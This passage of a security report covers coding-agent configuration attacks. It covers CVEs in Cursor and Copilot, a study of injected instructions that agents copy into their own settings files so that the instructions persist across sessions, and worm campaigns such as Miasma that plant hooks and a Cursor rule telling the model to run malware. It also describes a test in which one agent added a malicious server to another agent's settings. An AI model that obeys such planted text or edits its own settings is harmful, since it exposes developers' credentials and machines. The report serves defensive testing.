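Cursor fixed the first two of its flaws in version 1.3.9. NIST's *CVE-2025-54135 Detail* (2025) attributes the MCP flaw to an approval rule that covered changes to existing settings files of this type but not the creation of new ones. CVELogic's *CVE-2025-54130* (2025) gives the same cause for the flaw in editor settings. A regression test should therefore try both changing an existing file and creating a new one. CVE-2025-54135 is easy to confuse with MCPoison (CVE-2025-54136), which also concerns Cursor's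 MCP servers. In MCPoison, however, another person changed the file after the user had approved it.

For the Copilot flaw in the second row, MITRE's *CVE-2025-53773* gives a severity score of 7.8 and links to a patch from Microsoft. GCVE lists Visual Studio 2022 version 17.14.12 as the first fixed release. That version number does not apply to Copilot in VS Code, which is a separate program.

A Hacker News article (2025) about security researcher Ari Marzouk lists the flaws in the second and third rows. Marzouk found more than 30 flaws in AI code editors and extensions over six months. He argues that vendors treated the editors' older features as safe because they had existed for years. An editor setting that names a program to run was less risky when only a person could change it. A vendor that stops the agent from editing its own settings also has to protect the editor's settings.

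According to The Hacker News, the attacks on editor settings and workspace files depended on the agent writing to project files without asking, which it did by default. Anthropic responded to the editor-settings attack in Claude Code with a security warning.

Vendors do not always consider the injected text itself a vulnerability. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* reports that in October 2025 Microsoft declined to treat one such case as a security flaw because the behaviour matched the intended design of workspace trust. Lee and colleagues received similar answers from vendors whose rules exclude attacks triggered by a user's own action, but they argue that searching the web and cloning a repository are ordinary actions.

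Microsoft's reasoning is stronger for a file inside a trusted project than for a web page, because a user who trusts a project hasn't decided whether to trust the web. Microsoft did patch CVE-2025-53773, which suggests a workable boundary. A vendor may be unable to prevent hostile text from ever misleading a model, but it can prevent that text from changing which programs run.

### Following injected text into later sessions

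The 2026 study by Li and colleagues is more recent and more specific, since it names its agents and their versions. It covers 12 harnesses, including Claude Code 2.1.88, Codex 0.120.0 and a test build of Gemini CLI 0.39.0. It examines context privilege escalation, in which outside text moves to a place where the agent gives it more authority or keeps it longer.

Of the text a model receives, the vendor's built-in instructions rank highest, and tool output, including fetched web pages, ranks near the bottom. Text from a web page normally disappears when the session ends. If the agent copies that text into a file that the harness loads at startup, it can return in later sessions with a higher rank. Li and colleagues call a rise in rank "message-role escalation" and a move from one session to the whole project, or to all of a user's projects, "cross-scope escalation."

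They built a tool called CORA to look for such moves automatically. It works in four steps:

1. A language model reads the harness's source code and lists the places from which text can enter the context.
2. CORA puts a random string in each place, starts the agent and checks whether the string appears in a request to the model. This removes places that the language model listed by mistake.
3. CORA pairs each source with others that have more authority or a wider scope. It puts a harmless instruction in the weaker source, runs the agent and checks whether the instruction has reached the stronger one.
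4. It deletes the original instruction, starts the agent again with an unrelated task and looks for a harmless marker, such as a set phrase in the reply.

Because CORA deletes the original before the second run, the marker can come only from the copy.

The tool identified 463 sources and confirmed 282 of them. About a third of the confirmed sources (97) were in configuration files. Pairing the sources gave 1,761 candidate paths. The injected instruction reached the stronger source in 73% of the paths with GPT-5.4 mini and 74% with GPT-5.5. With either model, the marker then appeared in about 58% of all 1,761 paths.

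An attacker needs only one path that works, so these percentages don't measure an attacker's chance of success. They are also a poor guide to a typical agent, because OpenClaw, OpenCode and Goose account for more than half the paths. Claude Code's results varied by model. The marker appeared in 96% of its paths with GPT-5.4 mini and 61% with Claude Opus 4.6.

To check CORA, the researchers spent 40 hours listing the sources in Codex and Gemini CLI by hand. CORA found 28 of the 30 in Codex and 38 of the 42 in Gemini CLI, with one false report. It used simple instructions that a skilled attacker could improve on, so Li and colleagues treat the confirmed paths as a minimum.

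Ten of the 12 agents could change their own configuration files in autonomous mode, in which the agent works without asking before each step. Claude Code and Aider still asked for approval in this mode, although Aider runs commands from an existing configuration file without asking.

To find out whether an agent can change its own settings, testers can openly ask it to add a harmless marker to them, with no need for an injected instruction. They can do this in a disposable project with the agent in its most autonomous mode. They should try both a new settings file and an existing one, then repeat the request for the editor's settings. If the harness makes the change without requiring approval, it would do the same for any hostile instruction that the model accepted.

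OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged the study's findings. Li and colleagues also report that new versions of Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline reduce the risks, but do not identify the releases or say whether these agents now ask before changing their own settings. Until that is clear, developers can compare the settings files before and after each autonomous session.

Li and colleagues also want vendors to publish a context manifest that lists every source the harness loads, with each source's rank and scope. A manifest would save testers much of the inventory work that the KAIST researchers had to do. Testers would still have to compare it with what the agent loads in practice.

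### How willing developers are to delegate settings

A vendor could forbid agents to edit settings, but many developers want this help. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Cuckoo Attack*, surveyed users of AI code editors about six configuration tasks, mixed with seven unrelated ones to make the purpose less obvious. Respondents rated from 0 to 10 how willing they were to let an agent do each task, where 10 meant they had already let one do it.

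A high willingness, or past use, was common for all three of the tasks the researchers highlight:

- setting up a development environment from a project's README file (80%)
- creating or changing build configuration (74%)
- updating the editor's settings (73%)

The README result matters most because the agent turns text from the project's author into settings on the developer's machine.

The percentages combine people who had delegated a task with people who only said they would, so they do not show how often agents edit these files. The researchers recruited participants through professional networks and online forums, which may have attracted keen users of AI tools. The paper also gives two sample sizes, 124 in the main text and 112 in the appendix.

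The survey also asked about auto-approval, which lets an agent act without asking for permission at each step. Sixty-four respondents used it, more than half of either sample. Of these, 49 said they understood the risks, and 44 of those 49 answered "yes" or "maybe" when asked if they would keep using it.

More warnings about auto-approval would therefore probably change few habits. A harness can instead require separate approval for edits to settings that start programs, and show the new command, even when the user has approved everything else in advance.

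## Red Hat's scan of 3,171 public repositories

A coding agent that works as its vendor intends can still put its user at risk if the project it opens has careless settings. A team might let the agent run any Python program to avoid approval prompts, or let it download the newest version of an MCP server, and an outsider could later exploit either choice. Researchers at the software company Red Hat scanned public GitHub repositories in September 2026 to find out how common such settings are. *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) reports at least one security exposure in 409 of 2,660 working setups (15.4%). The paper defines an exposure as a setting that leaves a package's version open or approves a broad range of commands in advance.

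### Choosing the repositories

The researchers looked for projects that advertise their agent tooling. They used GitHub's topic labels, README files that mention agent configuration, thirty public lists and several plugin marketplaces. This produced 9,295 candidates, of which they removed about two-thirds:

- 3,065 had no agent component that the scanner recognised
- 1,633 had only instruction files
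- 1,322 had a single type of component and fewer than five skills
- 104 were duplicates, failed to download or scan, or dropped out in a later pass

They divided the remaining 3,171 repositories into 2,660 setups and 511 skill collections. A setup combines at least two types of component, such as skills and MCP server definitions. A skill collection has at least five skills and nothing else except instruction files, so it resembles a library from which developers copy what they need.

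### Four rounds of checking

The scanner, harness-eval, reads configuration files and applies fixed rules without using a model. One rule looks for MCP server definitions that name a package but no version. The researchers started with 31 rules.

They then wrote another program that downloaded the flagged repositories again, at the same commits, and applied the rules independently. It confirmed 8,435 of the 8,547 findings it could decide, including some from rules that the study did not report.

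A setting that both programs detect may not matter, for example if it is a server definition in a test file or a template that nobody runs. The researchers therefore grouped the findings into 744 pairs of one repository and one rule, and used a Claude model to classify each of the 158 doubtful pairs as a real defect or not. One of the researchers then reviewed the findings by hand.

The human verdicts matched the final labels in 93.3% of the 743 pairs that Kapner and colleagues could compare. For the 157 disputed pairs that the model had decided, agreement was 70.7%. The kappa statistic, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.76 overall and 0.23 for the disputed pairs.

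These figures imply about 50 disagreements, of which 46 were in disputed pairs. The overall agreement rate is high mainly because most pairs were easy, so it is a poor measure of how well the model handled the hard ones. The human verdicts are also an uncertain standard because they came from one person who already knew the scanner.

### What the scan found

The table shows how many repositories had each problem. A repository can have more than one, so the rows do not add up to the totals.

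| Finding | Setups | Skill collections |
|---|---|---|
| Unpinned MCP package | 260 (9.8%) | 0 |
| Broad permission to execute commands | 67 (2.5%) | 0 |
| Skill that approves a broad set of tools | 101 (3.8%) | 19 (3.7%) |
| **Any security exposure** | **409 (15.4%)** | **19 (3.7%)** |
| Subagent without a description | 22 (0.8%) | 0 |
| Skill without its standard header | 60 (2.3%) | 18 (3.5%) |
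| Skill header without a description | 4 (0.2%) | 0 |
| **Any reported finding** | **475 (17.9%)** | **35 (6.8%)** |

The missing descriptions and headers are formatting faults, not security faults, so 15.4% is the more useful total for the risks discussed here. Claude Code, for example, skips a subagent that has no description. The zeros for MCP packages and command permissions in skill collections do not mean that collections are safer, because a repository with either kind of setting could not count as a collection.

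When an MCP package is unpinned, it is usually because a server definition runs it through `npx` without a version number, the weakness Belt described. A new version may not reach every machine at once, because `npx` can reuse a copy it has already downloaded.

The 9.8% rate covers all 2,660 setups, including 1,597 that had no MCP configuration and so could not have an unpinned server. Among the 1,063 setups with an MCP configuration, the rate was 24.5%.

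MCP servers change often enough for this to matter. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of 21,643 servers, found that half of those with several versions had changed what they advertised to agents, and that two in five had done so silently. It also found 370 servers that had moved to a different host under the same name. Pinning a package does not protect against such a move, because the code runs on somebody else's machine.

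The broad permissions covered unrestricted shell access and programs that can run other code. For example, the rule `Bash(python:*)` lets the model run any Python program without asking. Such a rule takes effect only if the model proposes a matching command, whereas the harness starts an unpinned server automatically.

Claude Code applies a skill's approvals only until the user's next message and still enforces the user's prohibitions. Other agents may treat the approval field differently.

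### From 25.5% to 17.9%

The scanner's raw output flagged a quarter of the setups. Kapner and colleagues reached the reported figure in three steps.

| Stage | Setups flagged | Share | Removed at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 31 rules | 678 | 25.5% | – |
| Only the six reported rules | 503 | 18.9% | 175 |
| After correcting a misread permission | 488 | 18.3% | 15 |
| After the review of individual cases | 475 | 17.9% | 13 |

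Of the 203 setups that dropped out of the results, 175 did so because the researchers stopped counting 25 of the rules, so the model and the human reviewer did not remove most of the false alarms. The exact split depends on the order of the steps, since one setup can break several rules.

To qualify for the final six, a rule needed at least 50 findings with a clear result and at least 97% agreement between the two programs. The review also had to uphold at least 80% of the rule's cases, so the review affected the total indirectly as well. The researchers chose the rules using the same repositories they then reported on, so the rules might perform less well on new ones.

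Some of the discarded rules had found real problems. One flagged 71 repositories whose instruction files differed between agents. The review upheld 29 of these, but a team may have good reasons to give Codex and Claude Code different instructions. The 17.9% therefore covers only six chosen problems and leaves out some findings that the review upheld.

The low agreement on disputed cases hardly affects this total. The rate would have been 17.8% if the researchers had rejected every disputed case and 18.3% if they had accepted them all. But this range covers only cases where somebody noticed a possible mistake.

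### A permission rule that both programs misread

`find` is a standard program for searching folders, and its `-exec` option runs another command on each file it finds. Kapner and colleagues' scanner therefore treated a wildcard permission for `find` as permission to run any command, as did their second program.

According to Anthropic, a Claude Code rule such as `Bash(find *)` cannot approve a `find` command that runs other commands or deletes files, so in Manual mode the user still sees a prompt. The researchers noticed this when they checked their results against the documentation, and they removed 62 findings, 36 from settings files and 26 from skills. This reduced the number of setups flagged for broad execution permissions from 83 to 67.

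The second program could not have caught the mistake, because the same team wrote both programs from the same definitions. It could show that a repository contained a wildcard `find` rule, but not what Claude Code would do with that rule. The programs agreed completely on this category, which made the wrong findings look more reliable than they were.

The scanner's interpretation was correct for earlier versions of Claude Code. Anthropic's *Changelog* shows that Claude Code stopped approving these `find` commands automatically in version 2.1.113, released on April 17, 2026, before the scan on September 6. The setting still exposes developers who use an older version, although the corrected study no longer counts it.

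A static scanner therefore needs to record which version of the agent its rules describe. To check this rule, a tester can add the wildcard permission to a disposable project, ask Claude Code in Manual mode to run `find` with an `-exec` action that leaves a harmless marker, and see whether a permission prompt appears before the command runs. Repeating the test on new releases would show when the scanner's rule is out of date.

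Kapner and colleagues did not test all the other permission patterns this way, so similar mistakes may remain. The total could be too low because the rules omit certain build tools and Git permissions that can also run code.

### What the files cannot show

The researchers found settings in files and used documentation to work out what an agent should do with them, but they did not open the projects in an agent. They therefore cannot tell whether anyone trusted the folder, whether an organisation's policy or a sandbox blocked a setting, or what happened if it took effect.

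A setting's name can also mislead. In `dontAsk` mode, Claude Code refuses any action that would normally need approval, though the name might suggest that it will do anything without asking. Kapner and colleagues left permission modes out of their main figures for this reason.

Data from developers' machines comes closer to showing which settings are in use. Snyk (2026), a security company, reports that 50.8% of the developers it scanned had live MCP connections. Of the developers with MCP servers, one in 12 had a finding that Snyk rated high or critical. A live connection does not show that anyone has exploited it.

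The Red Hat study also gives no estimate of what the scanner missed, because the researchers reviewed only the findings it flagged. Static scanners can miss a great deal, as the HookPry study found with malicious plugins. Estimating what this one missed would require inspecting a sample of the repositories where it flagged nothing.

The security company Radware did part of this in a scan for passwords and access keys. *The New .env* describes a broad text search of about 100,000 agent instruction files, followed by a model's review of the matches. The researchers checked 210 of the model's verdicts by hand, including 120 matches it had dismissed, and found no real secret among those 120. The check shows that the model rarely discarded a real secret, but it does not cover secrets that the text search missed.

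### Other counts of agent settings

Red Hat's percentages do not describe public repositories in general. *A Dataset of Agentic AI Coding Tool Configurations* (Galster, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues, 2026) started from established, active projects, whether or not they advertised agent tooling. Of 36,710 software projects, 4,738 had some agent configuration, 124 had MCP configuration and 101 had hooks. About 0.3% of these projects therefore had MCP configuration, compared with 40% of Red Hat's setups. If a quarter of the 124 had an unpinned package, that would be about 30 of the 36,710 projects.

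Galster and colleagues probably undercount current use. They drew their sample in March 2026 and excluded projects less than 18 months old, which may be the most likely to have adopted agents from the start. Some settings are also stored outside the repository. For example, developers configure MCP servers for GitHub Copilot on GitHub's website, according to *Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (Galster, Abubakar and colleagues, 2026).

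Broad permissions seem to be more common in developers' private settings. UpGuard (2026), a security company, collected 18,470 `.claude/settings.local.json` files that developers had uploaded to GitHub. Of these, 14.5% allowed any use of Python, 14.4% any use of Node.js and 2.6% any use of the Bash shell. Only 1.1% prohibited anything. In Red Hat's study, 12.6% of the setups with hooks or settings files had any broad execution permission, although some setups in that group may have had no permission list.

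One likely reason for the difference is that Claude Code writes to the private file whenever a user chooses "Yes, and don't ask again" for a command, so permissions accumulate there. Developers who upload a private settings file may also be less careful than most. UpGuard found a wildcard permission for `find` in 29.0% of the files and warned about `-exec`. That warning was correct in January 2026, but since the April change it applies only to older versions of Claude Code.

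Codacy's *We Scanned 34,266 Repos* is harder to compare. The company, which sells code-checking tools, flagged 1,604 of its customers' repositories and counted 449 dangerous command permissions. It does not report how many of the 34,266 repositories contained agent files, so the share of repositories with agent files that had problems is unknown. Codacy looked mainly at instruction files, which cannot grant permissions in Claude Code, and it describes no check of its results.

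The dataset published with *MCP-Eco* (Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) allows a better check on Red Hat's figure for unpinned packages. It contains 9,200 MCP server declarations from public repositories, with the command and arguments for each, so anyone could calculate the share of pinned packages without running a server. The paper lists that share as a question for future research.

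## Attacks that have used these files

Kapner and colleagues counted settings that an outsider could exploit, but attackers have also planted their own. In 2026, security companies documented three campaigns that used project files to start malicious programs: fake job interviews, a batch of npm packages, and a worm called Miasma. (npm is both the main public registry of JavaScript packages and the tool that installs them.) The attackers wanted passwords and access keys.

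Few of the public reports include evidence from a victim's machine that the hostile file started a program there. Without that evidence, finding the file in a public project shows only that somebody tried the attack.

### Interviews that led to a trust prompt

Microsoft (2026) reported in March on Contagious Interview, a campaign that has targeted software developers since at least December 2022. The attackers pose as recruiters for cryptocurrency traders or AI companies. After a convincing technical interview, they ask the candidate to download a project and complete an exercise.

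In some cases, the malware starts when the candidate runs the project's npm package. In more recent ones, the candidate only has to open the project in VS Code and accept the trust prompt. VS Code then runs a task from the project's `.vscode/tasks.json` file, and the task downloads a backdoor, a program that lets the attacker control the machine remotely. The attackers have used it to look for passwords, signing keys and cryptocurrency wallets, record keystrokes and take screenshots.

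This is the best evidence that attackers have successfully used project settings, because Microsoft observed the intrusions at its own customers. Microsoft does not say how many victims there were. Trend Micro, another security company, describes the same sequence.

The attackers targeted job seekers who had little time. The attack also needed no flaw in the trust prompt of VS Code, which is not a coding agent. VS Code showed the prompt and ran the task after the user answered, as documented.

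VPN Central's *North Korean hackers abuse VS Code auto-run tasks to push StoatWaffle malware* reports that Microsoft has changed VS Code to prevent projects from starting automatic tasks unexpectedly. Users can still turn automatic tasks back on, or run the setup steps by hand if a recruiter asks them to. Microsoft recommends doing coding tests in a temporary virtual machine with no access to work credentials.

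### Packages that carried a Claude Code hook

The security company SafeDep reports in *Malicious npm Packages Backdoor Claude Code Sessions* that five malicious npm packages appeared within an hour, under names resembling those of real Supabase and Microsoft packages. Three came from one account and are covered by OSV's public record MAL-2026-3648, *Malicious code in auth-javascript (npm)*. SafeDep found the other two, which came from a second account. SafeDep's *Claude Code Hook Backdoors* dates the discovery to May 13, 2026.

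Each package contained the same program for stealing credentials and two ways to start it. An install script ran it when a developer installed the package. A session-start hook in the package's `.claude/settings.json` would run it again whenever Claude Code loaded that file, giving the attacker a chance to collect newer credentials.

The hook probably didn't work often. OSV and SafeDep both say it runs each time Claude Code opens the affected project. But npm installs packages in the project's `node_modules` subfolder, while Claude Code reads the project's settings from its `.claude` folder. The hook should therefore have stayed inactive unless the developer started Claude Code inside the package's folder or something copied the file into the project's `.claude` folder. SafeDep mentions such copying only as a reason to check the project's settings after removing the package. Neither OSV nor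 SafeDep reports a case in which the hook ran on a victim's machine.

The packages are good evidence that attackers want to use Claude Code's hooks, but weak evidence that the attackers succeeded in doing so here. The install script didn't need an agent, and the hook relied on a documented feature.

OSV's *Malicious code in claude-cup (npm)* (2026) describes a package from June that shows the technique more clearly. When a developer first ran the program, it read credential files from every user's home folder. Once its Claude Code hooks were in place, it read the files again each time the agent used a tool. The developer had already run the attacker's program, so the hooks only prolonged the theft.

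### How Miasma spread

Miasma belongs to a family of worms called Shai-Hulud, which has attacked open-source software since September 2025. SecurityWeek reports that the hacking group TeamPCP released the worm's source code in mid-May 2026, and that others soon produced variants. On June 1, Miasma infected 32 of Red Hat's npm packages. Microsoft (2026) traced the infection to the automated system that published them. The attackers used Red Hat's real publishing process, so the packages carried authentic signatures and a signature check would not have exposed them.

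From a defender's point of view, the worm works in a loop:

1. A developer or build server runs infected code, for example by installing a poisoned package.
2. The worm collects credentials for GitHub, npm and cloud services, and uploads them to new public GitHub repositories.
3. With a stolen npm token, it publishes infected versions of the victim's packages. With a stolen GitHub token, it adds itself to projects the victim can change, along with settings that will start it.
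4. Somebody else installs one of those packages or opens one of those projects, and the loop begins again.

On June 3, the worm spread through packages and projects at the same time. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* describes how the worm used one maintainer's token to change five projects in 49 seconds. Each commit was labeled as a dependency update but updated no dependencies. Instead, it added a large file containing the worm, along with four small settings files to start it, and changed the project's existing `package.json` file to start it too. A new repository for stolen data had appeared 25 seconds before the first commit, which suggests that the worm used the token almost immediately. SafeDep could not determine how the attackers first obtained the token.

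SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* counts seven programs whose files the campaign used.

| Program | What the worm planted | When it starts the worm |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code and Gemini CLI | A session-start hook | When a session starts in the folder |
| Cursor | A rule telling the model to run the worm | If the model obeys and the harness allows the command |
| VS Code | An automatic task | When the folder opens, if VS Code allows such tasks |
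| npm | A replacement for the project's test command | When somebody runs the tests |
| Composer and Bundler (package managers for PHP and Ruby) | A command in the package manager's file | Usually when a developer installs dependencies |

Only the Cursor rule is prompt injection, but the model could also trigger the npm entry by running the project's tests, which coding agents often do as part of ordinary work. This could start the worm even if the agent has read no hostile instructions.

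Accounts differ on whether the user saw a prompt first. Fogel (2026), in *Your agents answer to Hades*, writes that several of these settings run without one. SafeDep says in its article on configuration files that most run after a one-time trust prompt. Both can be right, because a developer who trusted the project before the infection could have a stale approval of the kind Mindgard reported in February, and so see no new prompt.

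Tenable reports that the worm also searches the developer's home folder for agents' settings files and adds its hook there. Deleting the infected project does not remove this hook. Claude Code treats a hook in the user's general settings as the user's own, so it runs in other projects as well.

### How many projects Miasma reached

SafeDep searched GitHub for the planted Claude Code and Gemini CLI files and found both in 123 repositories. It later reported 121, and StepSecurity, another security company, reported at least 113. All three counts are probably too low, because GitHub's search covers only each project's default branch, and the worm avoided default branches in the sample that Microsoft analysed. On the same day, the package route produced 57 malicious npm packages in more than 286 versions.

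The best-known and least certain part of the outbreak began on June 5, when somebody used a Microsoft contributor's account to add the worm to `Azure/durabletask`, a Microsoft project. *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again*, StepSecurity's report on the incident (Kurmi, 2026), shows that the commit was labeled as a source code change but only added five files, and that it was falsely dated March 2020. Hours later, GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories in 105 seconds.

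Kurmi documents a malicious commit in only one of the 73 disabled repositories, and SafeDep's search adds a second, `Azure-Samples/llm-fine-tuning`. Many summaries still treat all 73 as infected. The Hacker News (2026) describes them as compromised, and Fogel says the worm reached them. OpenSourceMalware's *Miasma Blight Reaches Microsoft*, where the list first appeared, called the link to Miasma circumstantial. An article published by HaystackID likewise notes that the public evidence does not show whether the disabled repositories carried the worm. Kurmi checked 16 similar Microsoft repositories and found that GitHub had not disabled them, so GitHub evidently had some reason to choose these 73. That reason could equally have been a shared contributor or an infected file.

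Microsoft told The Hacker News that it had removed repositories while it investigated "potential malicious content", and that it had notified a small number of customers who might have downloaded some.

Attackers had already used the same contributor's account on May 19 to publish three malicious versions of the project's Python package. Kurmi offers three explanations for why the account appeared again: Microsoft may not have replaced all the stolen credentials, the contributor may have opened an infected project and lost new ones, or the attackers may have used another person's token and forged the name. Nothing published so far shows which is correct. The second would be a rare case in which an infection could be traced to a planted setting.

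The collections of stolen data on GitHub show that Miasma had many victims, but not how many of them ran it by opening a project in an agent rather than by installing a package.

### Containment and clean-up

Several measures slowed the worm. After Microsoft shared its findings, npm removed the infected Red Hat material and restricted who could publish under Red Hat's name. GitHub cancelled all npm tokens that could publish packages without a second login step. Disabling the 73 repositories kept people from downloading them, but it also broke many companies' automated deployments, because one repository contained a tool they use to deploy software to Microsoft's cloud. According to Expert Insights' *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft’s GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials* (2026), Microsoft said it had restored the repositories after review.

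Developers who may have an infected copy of a project should not open it in an editor or agent, or run its tests. SafeDep advises deleting the copy and downloading a version from before the infection. The worm's main file changes between waves, so searching for a known fingerprint can miss it, but the small settings files that start it are easier to recognise. Anyone who has already opened the project should treat the machine as compromised, replace every credential stored there, and check their own projects for unexpected commits, as Kurmi recommends. They also need to inspect the agents' settings in their home folder because of the hook Tenable describes.

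Microsoft found that the worm plants a decoy token and may erase the user's home folder if somebody revokes that token. A responder should therefore stop the worm before revoking tokens, and do so from a different machine.

None of this ended the attacks. ThaiCERT's *Miasma Malware Campaign Found Hiding Malicious Code* describes another wave on June 24, in which an attacker used one maintainer's account to infect more than 20 package versions in under three seconds. *The worm you catch by opening a file* (Heaton, 2026), citing The Register, reports that an August variant called ChainDrop infected 444 packages and could start when a developer opened a project in VS Code. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that in September the security company Aikido found an older Shai-Hulud payload in four new npm releases.

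Attackers have also tried plain instruction files. Workloft's *A daily scan for poisoned agent-config files* (2026) says that in October the software company JFrog reported 42 repositories containing malicious AGENTS.md files.

### How far fixing the audited flaws would have helped

Microsoft, SafeDep and Kurmi do not report that any of the three campaigns exploited a flaw in a coding agent or editor. The attackers used hooks, tasks, rules and scripts as designed. Fixing the flaws that Check Point, Sonar and Manifold found would therefore have done little to stop these attacks. Those fixes protect developers who decline the trust prompt, and the attacks targeted people with a good reason to accept it.

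Vendors have resisted some changes that would have helped more. If Claude Code had prompted users again when a project's hooks changed, contributors to an infected project could have noticed the new command. This would not have protected someone opening the project for the first time, and it would not have affected the Cursor rule or the replaced test command.

Miasma also exposes a weakness in the vendors' view that settings in a trusted folder can be allowed to run. The maintainer whose five projects SafeDep followed was a victim of the attack. Developers who trusted that maintainer were right about the person, but the worm could still use their earlier approval.

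Requiring a second person to review every change, as Kurmi recommends, would have blocked some of the spread. Miasma wrote directly to the main branches of the five projects, and Microsoft's sample skipped branches that required such a review. A reviewer could still overlook the planted settings.

Attackers may have exploited the audited flaws even though these reports do not mention them. A flaw that runs code before the trust prompt would suit a quiet attack on one person, which researchers are less likely to find than a worm that leaves public commits. Attackers also had little need for such flaws while ordinary features were enough.

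That could change if vendors restrict those features. *Shai-Hulud's New Frontier* (Yassin and Rapoport, 2026) reports that npm turned off install scripts by default on July 8, and that within a month a new wave of attacks was relying on editor and agent settings instead. The npm change cannot be the whole explanation, because Miasma had planted such settings in early June. OpenSourceMalware traces the VS Code technique back further, to a group aligned with North Korea and then to an earlier worm in the Shai-Hulud family. If agents begin to ask before running every new hook, a flaw that bypasses that prompt will become more valuable to attackers.

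## How to test a coding agent before and after release

Most of the audits relied on one or two methods, and each method misses flaws that another would reveal. Check Point worked from the documentation and did not report Claude Code's early Git calls. Sonar recorded the agent's startup, but that recording could not have revealed an approval that stays valid after the project changes. A vendor therefore needs to use several methods before a release and repeat the tests afterwards, because a new version can reintroduce an old flaw.

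### What each method can find

| Method | Flaws it finds | Access it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading documentation | Settings that take effect too early, or from the wrong file | The manual and a copy of the agent | Undocumented settings, and settings of other programs such as Git |
| Startup tracing | Programs and files the agent uses before the trust prompt | A machine that can record processes and file access | Features that the user starts later |
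| Traffic interception | Early requests, redirected addresses and exposed keys | A proxy that the agent's traffic passes through | Commands that send nothing over the network |
| Code review | Faulty checks, such as an approval that covers only a server's name | Source code, or a readable copy of the released program | Code on the vendor's servers, and behaviour that depends on the machine |
| Variant testing | A known flaw in another product, feature or version | Details of the first flaw and a copy of each product | New kinds of flaw |
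| Change-after-approval tests | Stale approvals | A project the tester can edit after approving it | Code that runs before any approval |
| Static scanning | Risky settings in projects | The projects' files | Whether the agent acts on those settings |

Unlike the other methods, static scanning examines projects rather than the agent. It can help an organisation decide which repositories to clean up, but its rules have to match the agent's current behaviour, as Red Hat's researchers learned when their scanner misread a permission.

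A team with little time could begin with a startup trace, which takes only one launch. If the trace leads the team to a project-controlled command that runs before the trust prompt, the vendor will find it hard to call that behavior intended. Most disputes between researchers and vendors concern what happens after the user accepts the prompt.

### Listing the settings that can start a program

Before testing, the vendor lists every setting that can start a program, change which program starts or redirect the agent's requests. The vendor begins with the documentation, adds undocumented settings from the source code, and uses a startup trace to find outside programs that have their own settings.

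The website Agent Safehouse has published an inventory of Codex's configuration files, based on the source code. It shows that the environment variable `CODEX_HOME` can replace the user's usual Codex folder with another. A tester who looked only in the usual folder would miss any settings in the replacement.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* suggests another kind of entry. It advises agent developers to be as cautious about opening a project, loading its settings, and letting the agent accept connections from the same machine as they would be about a request from the internet.

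For each setting, the vendor then records which files may contain it and what the user has to approve first. For example, the vendor might let a project define an MCP server but not approve one. An automatic check can compare this record with the settings the program accepts and stop a release if any setting is missing from the record. Somebody would have to decide who controls a new setting before users receive it. Such a check might have helped with Claude Code's file-search command, which Anthropic introduced in one version and had to put behind the trust prompt in a later one.

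### Preparing a disposable machine

Each test should start from the same clean state, which is easiest on a virtual machine with a saved snapshot. In *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering*, Gore (2026) restored the test server to a snapshot after every test and started a new agent session each time. The machine should contain only fake credentials.

The test machine should also have only one agent installed. Gore asked Pi, an open-source agent, to add a malicious MCP server. Pi has no built-in support for MCP servers, so it searched the machine, found Claude Code and added the server to Claude Code's settings. Anyone who then tested Claude Code on that machine could have blamed it for a change that Pi made.

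Test material can also reach agents outside the test. After an internal exercise, staff at Anthropic posted a working malicious prompt in the company's Slack, and somebody pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. The staff added a marker to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt. Test projects with harmless markers are less dangerous, but an agent that opens one by accident can still confuse the results.

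### An example with 144 checks

Suppose, as an illustration, that an agent has 12 settings that can start a program. Each can appear in three files: the project's shared settings, the project's private settings and the user's general settings. The tester checks every combination at four moments:

- while the trust prompt is unanswered
- after the user refuses
- after the user accepts
- after somebody changes the setting in an accepted project

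This gives 12 × 3 × 4 = 144 checks. In each one, the setting runs a harmless marker that records the time, the process that started it and the name of the check. The tester writes down the result expected under the vendor's stated rules before running the check, so that nobody can later decide a surprising result was intended.

The next table covers one of the 12 settings, a command that the agent runs repeatedly to fill the status line. The imaginary agent in this example opens a refused folder in a restricted mode and applies the user's own settings everywhere. The only failure is in bold.

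| File | Prompt unanswered | After refusal | After acceptance | After a later change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project, shared | Did not run | Did not run | Ran | Asked again first |
| Project, private | **Ran, but should not have** | Did not run | Ran | Asked again first |
| User | Ran | Ran | Ran | Ran |

The tester first repeats the failed check without the setting, as a control. The tester should also use the process recorded in the original log to confirm that the harness, not the terminal or an editor, started the command.

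The neighbouring cells help narrow down the cause. The shared file passed at the same moment, so the harness holds back some project commands until the user answers. The private file passed after refusal, so the harness eventually identified the file as belonging to the project. The harness probably ran the command before determining who controlled the private file.

The tester then looks at the same cell for the other 11 settings. If they all fail, the harness probably loads the private file too early, and one fix could cover all 12. If only the status line fails, that feature may read the file separately.

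After the fix, the tester reruns all 144 checks, including those in which the command should run, because a change that broke the status line altogether would also leave the log empty.

These checks try one setting at a time, but Check Point and Sonar each found a flaw that needed two settings. Twelve settings form 66 pairs, which would need 792 checks if both settings were always in the same file. If each check took one minute, a machine could finish them in about 13 hours. Check Point's two settings were in different files, so a full test of pairs would take longer.

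Headless runs add another 72 checks, because each setting and file needs a first run and a run after a change. The tester should also run a proxy during the checks that leave the prompt unanswered, to catch exposed keys.

### A published suite of 23 tests

Gore's July 2026 study includes the exact prompt and pass criteria for each of its 23 tests. Nine tests involve hostile content or exposed credentials, six skills, two tool permissions and six the sandbox. Gore ran the tests on Claude Code and Codex with and without added security controls. With the controls, the overall score rose from 60.9% to 87.0% for Claude Code and from 45.7% to 69.6% for Codex.

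None of the 23 tests covers hooks or checks what a project can start before the user trusts it. Gore also set both agents to allow all actions. So an agent could pass every test and still have all the flaws Check Point found.

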